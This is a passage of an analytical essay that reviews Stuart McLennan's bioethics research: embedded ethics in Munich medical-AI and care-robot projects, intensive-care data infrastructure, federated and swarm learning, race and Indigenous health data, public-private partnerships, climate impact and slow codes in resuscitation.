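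In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025), ethicists embedded in 4D PICTURE, a cancer-care project, favour embedded ethics but warn that an ethicist close to the research may neglect more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on health care. A reply based on the 2022 paper would be that embedded ethics is one approach among several. This seems right, and it means that somebody outside the project still has to ask whether the project should exist.

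### From proposal to toolbox

The Munich group then began to write about its own experience. In *Toward best practices in embedded ethics* (2023), Tigard, Braun, McLennan and colleagues suggested that teams agree early on what key terms mean, adapt to each other's working habits and schedules, and involve everyone in the ethical discussions. Ethicists should use concrete examples but leave some room for theory, and they must protect confidential information. Most of this advice would help any team that combines several disciplines.

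Tigard, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Ethics and the “Soft Impacts” of Technology*, discussed effects that are qualitative and easy to miss at first. They argued that embedded ethics might benefit developers as well as users by making developers more sensitive to these effects. They acknowledged that only substantial long-term studies could confirm this with much confidence, but thought the possibility alone could encourage wider adoption. Institutions that adopted embedded ethics for this reason would be spending money on an unconfirmed benefit, though it is a reasonable one to hope for.

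The most practical publication, *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024), appeared in December 2024. McLennan and Buyx jointly supervised the work, which drew on seven projects at the Technical University of Munich since 2019 and described nine methods. By then the group called its approach "Embedded Ethics and Social Science", a name that reflects these methods.

At the start of a project, the embedded researcher reviews the literature and analyses the stakeholders, meaning everyone the technology involves, affects or interests. The researcher observes the team's daily work and holds peer-to-peer interviews, in which colleagues examine assumptions they normally take for granted. Focus groups and individual interviews include patients, health workers and others outside the team. Bias analyses check whether the data represent the intended users and whether the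 developers have left out something important. Finally, workshops feed the findings back into development, and joint publications share them with engineers and doctors as well as ethicists.

Willem and her co-authors acknowledge that these are mostly established research methods. They see turning the findings into ethical guidance throughout a project as the distinctive part. For this step they mention wide reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgements about cases, their principles and their background theories until these fit together. This method partly answers Bleher and Braun, but the toolbox still gives much more detail on how to gather views than on how to choose between them.

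Embedded ethics is also expensive. The group recommends at least one full-time post for the whole of a project, but recognises that many teams, particularly in poorer countries, can't afford it. It recommends that these teams embed someone for selected phases only. This concession is sensible, but it gives up some of the continuity that was supposed to distinguish embedded ethics from occasional advice.

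### A care robot and its data recorder

The best-documented of the seven projects is Responsible Robotics, which ran from 2020 to 2024. Its researchers joined a Munich programme developing GARMI, a humanoid robot intended to assist older people and support telemedicine and rehabilitation. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) describes this collaboration. McLennan did not co-write the paper, but it builds on his 2020 proposal.

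The robotics programme had begun in 2018, so the embedded researchers missed its formative stage, but they arrived while the engineers were working on the first prototype. Through interviews and observation, they found that the engineers' meetings with health workers focused on acceptance of the robots. The engineers asked for feedback, but they mainly showed videos, let people operate a robot arm and assured them there was nothing to fear. The social scientists objected that such meetings teach engineers little about nursing.

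They then held a workshop in which three roboticists and three nursing experts built models from Lego bricks. According to Willem and colleagues, the task was to build a care robot together and discuss the values it embodied, and the participants ended by agreeing on a framework for responsible robotics research. In separate focus groups, nursing students suggested ways of setting up the robots that the researchers had not thought of.

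A later study led to a change in the robot's design. The ethicists had been discussing responsibility as a philosophical concept, but the legal scholars raised the more immediate question of how to establish what happened if the robot hurt someone. The engineers proposed a data recorder. Focus groups with health workers and members of the public then helped the team see that accountability involves more people than technical investigators. The team therefore designed a recorder with a visual display, so that nurses and older users could follow the evidence too. The team also limited how much data was stored and added strict security measures.

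Some of the work ran into problems. Members of the public kept moving from the researchers' modest scenarios to superintelligence or robots that replace nurses, which gave the engineers little they could use. Doctoral students also found that the joint work came on top of their degree requirements.

### Has embedding changed products?

The data recorder is the clearest evidence that embedded ethics has influenced a technical design. Breuer and colleagues can trace the feature from an ethical and legal concern, through the focus groups, to the design. They cannot rule out that the engineers would have built a recorder anyway, since there was no comparable project without embedded researchers. The display for non-experts is more persuasive evidence than the recorder, because it came from the discussion about who should take part in an investigation. But Breuer and colleagues do not report whether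 nurses or older people can use it.

The embedded team also worked under unusually good conditions. It had its own grant from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, so it did not depend on the robotics programme for money. The grant also paid for two roboticists to work as full members of the team, and the university supported the collaboration. The team's independence is a good answer to the objection about power, but an ethicist paid by the company they work with would not have it.

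The other projects in the toolbox offer more limited evidence. In DR-AI, a skin and X-ray imaging project, a workshop informed the limitations section of a technical paper and led to a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose and performance for later users. Willem and her co-authors report these changes to the documentation but no change to the model itself.

In MedAIcine, researchers tested systems that look for anomalies in chest X-rays. The gap in performance between male and female patients was larger among older people, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. This result was measured and does not rest on anyone's impression of the collaboration, but the toolbox does not record whether the developers corrected the fault.

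METHAD is closer to an example of a change in a product. Its team of two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor built a program to help with moral dilemmas in hospitals, and included the patient's expected quality of life alongside life expectancy. But a program that gives ethical advice needs an ethicist, so the case provides little evidence about ordinary diagnostic software.

The evidence that embedding changes people is weaker. Breuer and her co-authors say that the roboticists, especially those trained in focus-group methods, became more open to health workers' concerns. They rightly call this evidence tentative, because it comes from the participants' own reflections. Having roboticists among the authors makes it more credible than a report by ethicists alone, but colleagues who have worked together for four years are not neutral judges of their collaboration.

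More recent publications mainly show that the idea has spread. In the focus group study *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), developers themselves suggested including bioethicists on research teams. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), a review, recommends embedded ethics for AI in radiology and cancer care, including after a system is in use. Researchers in Munich have also applied it to PhysioMio, a wearable device for stroke rehabilitation. For *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026), they studied the views of patients and physical therapists while the developers were still working on a prototype. This follows the advice to start early and gives the developers a chance to act on the findings.

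## Research on medical AI and health data, 2024–2026

Embedded ethics is useful only if hospitals can run the AI tools it helps develop. For *Building a house without foundations?*, McLennan, Fiske and Celi (2024) asked intensive-care staff in 24 countries whether their hospitals could run AI tools, and most said they could not.

### Intensive care on paper

Between December 2021 and August 2022, the team interviewed 59 people by telephone or video, including 41 doctors, 11 nurses and four pharmacists. The researchers chose most participants to cover different backgrounds and regions, and found the rest by referral.

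Most interviewees said that few of the measurements from intensive care monitors and ventilators ended up in a usable database. These devices measure patients continuously, which makes intensive care seem a natural place for AI, but staff copied the readings from the screen onto paper or typed them into an electronic record. One doctor pointed out that nobody can do this minute by minute, and that the copied number may be wrong. Only a few interviewees, all in large specialist hospitals in rich countries, worked in units that recorded most data automatically. Even there, staff usually had to verify the data at intervals, and they often confirmed large amounts without checking them closely.

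McLennan and his co-authors found the main gap between those few hospitals and almost all the others, rather than between rich and poor countries. One doctor in a rich country thought its intensive-care units were 15 or 20 years behind American ones in managing data, and would rather spend a million dollars on two more beds than on an AI system. The gap between countries still matters, though, since some interviewees in poorer ones didn't even have a stable electricity supply.

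All the interviewees were broadly positive about AI. They worried about biased training data and colleagues losing skills, but most did not mind if nobody could explain how a system reached its answer. They cared more about evidence that it was safe and helpful, and several said they already relied on machines they didn't understand. This is a useful corrective to the emphasis on explainability in AI ethics, although most of the interviewees had never used AI at work.

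The study can't show what share of intensive-care units lack digital records. Fifteen of the 24 countries had only one or two interviewees, and sub-Saharan Africa had four in total. The authors base their statements about the "vast majority" of units on what interviewees told them about their own and neighbouring hospitals. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and the authors exclude large language models from their conclusions. A language model can work from typed notes, so it may suit some units that could not run a predictive model on monitor data.

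The paper concludes that it is unethical to put massive resources into AI without first building the digital infrastructure. This assumes, without support from the interviews, that the money could have gone into infrastructure instead. That is plausible for public research grants but much less so for private investment. The paper later allows for building the infrastructure "in parallel", which is easier to defend because an AI project may itself pay for better records.

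They also want intensive-care societies to agree on what a unit must have in place before it uses AI. Celi has since co-written a consensus paper, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, with Cecconi, Greco and colleagues. The trade article *Artificial intelligence in critical care medicine* reports on an expert consensus and describes most AI tools in the field as poorly validated in real-world settings, a problem that better records alone would not fix.

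### What federated learning leaves open

Several interviewees complained that data-protection rules vary between institutions and that some colleagues refuse to share data for competitive reasons. Federated learning is one way to avoid both problems. Each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patients' data and sends only the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to a central server. The server merges them and sends the result back for another round of training.

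Suppose three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients train a model that predicts deterioration from the level of lactate in the blood. To keep things simple, the model has one parameter, the number of points that each unit of lactate adds to a patient's risk score. The hospitals arrive at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.05. The server weights these values by the number of patients:

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.425

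The server has received three numbers and no patient records. This protects patients' privacy, but not completely, because attackers can sometimes infer things about patients from a model's parameters.

Suppose the third hospital's value is low only because it measures lactate in milligrams per decilitre, while the others use millimoles per litre. One millimole per litre is about nine milligrams per decilitre, so its 0.05 is equivalent to 0.45, right between the other two. Whoever runs the server can't see this and may conclude that the third hospital's patients are different. When that hospital uses the shared model, a patient with a lactate level of 36 (4 in the other unit) gets a score of 15.3 instead of 1.7. A local test would catch an error this large but could easily miss a subtler problem, such as slightly different criteria for diagnosing sepsis.

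We also can't tell from the arithmetic whether the patients agreed. Even if a patient at the first hospital objects to commercial use of her data, her record still influences a model that a company may sell, although the record itself stays at the hospital.

In *Federated learning is not a cure-all for data ethics* (2024), Bak, Madai and colleagues, with McLennan as last author, accept that federated learning can help with privacy but deny that it resolves all the underlying ethical concerns. Hospitals still need a justification for using the data, such as consent, and bias is harder to detect when each hospital sees only its own records. A malicious participant could also "poison" the model with manipulated data. In the example, if the third hospital sent −4 instead of 0.05, the merged value would fall to 0.02 and the model would almost ignore lactate. The University of Queensland's *New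 research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* describes a separate review that also found unsolved governance problems.

Keeping records in place has an ethical advantage beyond secrecy. Jacquemin (2025) points out that it makes withdrawal of consent much simpler to honour, because the record stays in one institution instead of being copied to a database abroad. The institution can then leave the record out of future training, but removing what a finished model has already learned from it is much harder.

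In *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare*, Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2026) used the term "federation opacity" for the central problem of federated learning, that nobody can access, analyse or curate all the data behind a model. McLennan and seven co-authors replied in August 2026 with *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?* (Bak, Warnat-Herresthal et al., 2026), which discussed a newer technique that doesn't need a central server. In swarm learning, hospitals exchange parameters directly, and a shared tamper-resistant ledger triggers the choice of a temporary leader to merge them. A 2021 study led by Warnat-Herresthal used swarm learning to train classifiers for COVID-19, tuberculosis and leukaemia, which outperformed classifiers trained at single sites.

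The ledger records who submitted an update and when, which makes faults easier to trace. Bak and her co-authors acknowledge that it does not show whether the underlying data were good or establish who should investigate a harm. They therefore want each network to settle data standards, quality checks and liability before training begins. They also warn against rewarding hospitals only for the amount of data they contribute, because a small hospital may treat patients missing from other hospitals' records.

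Their answer is sensible, but it gives swarm learning a little too much credit. They count it as an advantage that all participants must agree on a data standard before training. This rule would have prevented the mix-up over lactate units, but a network with a central server could impose it too. All of them except Warnat-Herresthal belong to a funded swarm learning project, so they have some stake in the technique's success, though their main conclusion is that governance matters more than the choice of technique.

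### Should hospitals record race?

Suppose ten hospitals each treat 30 patients from an ethnic minority, and a model misses the diagnosis in a tenth of them. Each hospital sees about three misses, too few to distinguish from bad luck. Together they have 30 misses among 300 patients, a total they could calculate without sharing patient records. But they can do so only if they know which patients belong to the minority, and hospitals in many countries don't collect this information.

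In *Weighing the benefits and risks of collecting race and ethnicity data* (2025), Fiske, Blacker and colleagues, with McLennan again as last author, argue that it is difficult to find or correct bias in a medical AI system without such data. For example, researchers were able to expose the fault in the American algorithm that used cost as a measure of need only because they had data on patients' race. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that removing race from a model can make it less fair if race is associated with health differences that the other variables don't capture.

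However, Fiske and her co-authors warn that doctors could treat a social category as a biological one, and that someone could misuse the records. They mention genocide and colonialism, which is reasonable given Germany's history. The Race Equality Foundation (2026), a British organisation, attributes Germany's reluctance to count people by race to the Holocaust, and says that collecting data by racial category is a crime in France. Fiske and her colleagues conclude that collecting such data carefully is key to building better algorithms.

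The danger of misuse is the strongest objection, because a later government may remove the safeguards, and the patients at risk are the ones the data should help. A more practical objection is that the records may be wrong. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (2025) describes how hospitals collect the information inconsistently and staff misclassify patients, which undermines both the models and the methods for detecting bias. Both objections are weaker against a limited study in which volunteers state their own ethnicity and researchers use the answers only to test a model. Such a study would provide less information than routine recording, but it seems a better place for a country like Germany to start.

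"Competing interests: digital health and indigenous data sovereignty" (2024), by Ashley Cordes, McLennan and five co-authors, discusses the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection and use of data about themselves. As the title indicates, the claim is that digital health and Indigenous data sovereignty can conflict. Developers want large datasets that many people can reuse, while a community that governs its data may refuse or set conditions. The argument for giving communities this control is that individual consent doesn't protect a group. If researchers link a people to a stigmatised illness, the result affects members who never took part.

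The main difficulty is that refusing to share data can also harm patients. Some of the intensive-care interviewees feared that AI would work badly for Indigenous patients if the training data included too few of them. It may also be unclear who can speak for a community, especially when a member wants to share data and the community's leaders do not. These concerns don't justify taking the data without permission, but they do suggest that developers should negotiate terms early and offer the community something in return.

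### Companies, public money and the climate

The question of who benefits also arises when hospitals give companies access to patient data. In 2015, a London hospital let Google's AI company DeepMind use 1.6 million patient records, without the patients' consent, for an app to detect kidney injury. The British data-protection regulator later found that the agreement broke the law. In *A scoping review of ethical aspects of public-private partnerships in digital health*, Bak, Horbach, Buyx and McLennan (2025) examined this case and similar ones. They analysed 46 publications, more than half of them about Europe, and made 15 recommendations. For example, partners should agree on prices and intellectual property at the start, no company should get exclusive access to data, and public health systems should have free use of the resulting products.

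The review's more original claim is that governments and universities, like companies, pursue money and prestige. Bak and her co-authors therefore prefer the term "economization" to the "Googlization" of health that other scholars had warned about. In 1998, for example, Iceland gave the company deCODE Genetics exclusive rights to build a national health database at a time when fish stocks were falling and the country wanted a new source of income. Officials can call such income a public benefit, but the authors found no agreement in the literature on whether economic growth should count as one. They want partnerships to state what benefit they expect, and they suggest including patient or citizen groups as formal third partners.

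None of the 46 publications described such a three-way partnership, so although the proposal is attractive, there is no evidence yet that it would shift power towards patients. The recommendations as a whole synthesize scholars' proposals, and nobody has compared partnerships that follow the recommendations with partnerships that don't. Companies may also decline to invest if they must provide the product to their main customer for free.

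The advice on consent is also hard to reconcile with some of McLennan's earlier work. The review recommends that patients should normally have to opt in before a partnership uses their data for anything beyond their own care. In 2019, he and two colleagues worried that consent rules would keep whole countries out of intensive-care databases, partly because many intensive-care patients are too ill to consent. Commercial involvement may justify the stricter standard, since many people who accept academic research object to companies profiting from their records. The review does allow a transparent opt-out system if the public supports it and there are good reasons for one, presumably including incapacity in intensive care.

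The authors call on public research bodies to write national and international ethics guidelines for these partnerships, and say stricter enforcement may be necessary against companies that use ethics mainly for show. This goes further than the 2022 paper on embedded ethics, which relied more on companies seeing the commercial value of ethical advice.

"Climate change and health: the next challenge of ethical AI" (2025), by Fiske, McLennan and four co-authors, extends AI ethics from its usual focus, the patients whose data a system uses or whose treatment it affects, to people who may never encounter the technology. Data centres need electricity and water, and their emissions contribute to heatwaves and other threats to health, often in places that gain little from medical AI. On this view, hospitals should consider a system's environmental impact as well as its accuracy and fairness.

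One could reasonably object to a general rule of using less AI in hospitals on the grounds that medical AI accounts for only a small part of all computing, so restraint would achieve little and might deprive patients of useful tools. A program that prevents even a few stays in intensive care may save more energy than it uses. The argument is weaker against measuring energy use, because without measurements nobody can tell which programs save more than they consume.

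### Present role and work outside AI

McLennan's 2026 profile at the Technical University of Munich has the heading "Director of Research", but the text below still calls him a senior research associate. The new title probably describes a responsibility within the institute rather than a different post. He has also kept his links with Basel. The University of Basel announced the paper on race and ethnicity data in *New article by PD Dr. Stuart McLennan*, and the swarm learning commentary lists University Hospital Basel as his second affiliation.

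McLennan has led nine funded projects worth about €451,000, an average of roughly €50,000 each. A grant of that size is enough for an interview study or a literature review, but not for the full-time embedded researcher that the Munich toolbox recommends. He teaches a seminar on ethics and palliative care, a course on ethics in global health, and one on AI ethics in medical imaging at the university hospital. He has also developed a teaching programme in German and English for medical students in Germany, Switzerland and Austria.

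Much of his recent work is unrelated to AI. In 2025 he co-wrote articles on how older prisoners cope with imprisonment, on consent to randomisation in a Swiss HIV study, and on whether animal experiments in homeopathy can be justified. His list of publications includes nothing on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

McLennan's 2025 article on "slow codes", written with Bak and Kathrin Knochel and published in *Bioethics*, returns to the subject of his master's thesis. Slow codes are half-hearted resuscitation attempts, which staff usually make because they believe CPR can't help the patient. McLennan and his co-authors blame "ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies". This explanation makes sense if a hospital requires CPR for every patient without a recorded decision against it, because staff who consider it harmful must then perform it, openly refuse or pretend to try. A better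 policy would let them withhold CPR openly, which is consistent with McLennan's view since 2012 that CPR policies should serve the patient's interests.

Even if the policy is at fault, a slow code deceives the family, and a doctor who objects to the policy could say so before the patient's heart stops. Some doctors may also stage slow codes to avoid a painful conversation with relatives who want everything done, and a new policy would not make that conversation easier. The training and support that McLennan recommends for conversations about medical errors would probably help more in such cases.
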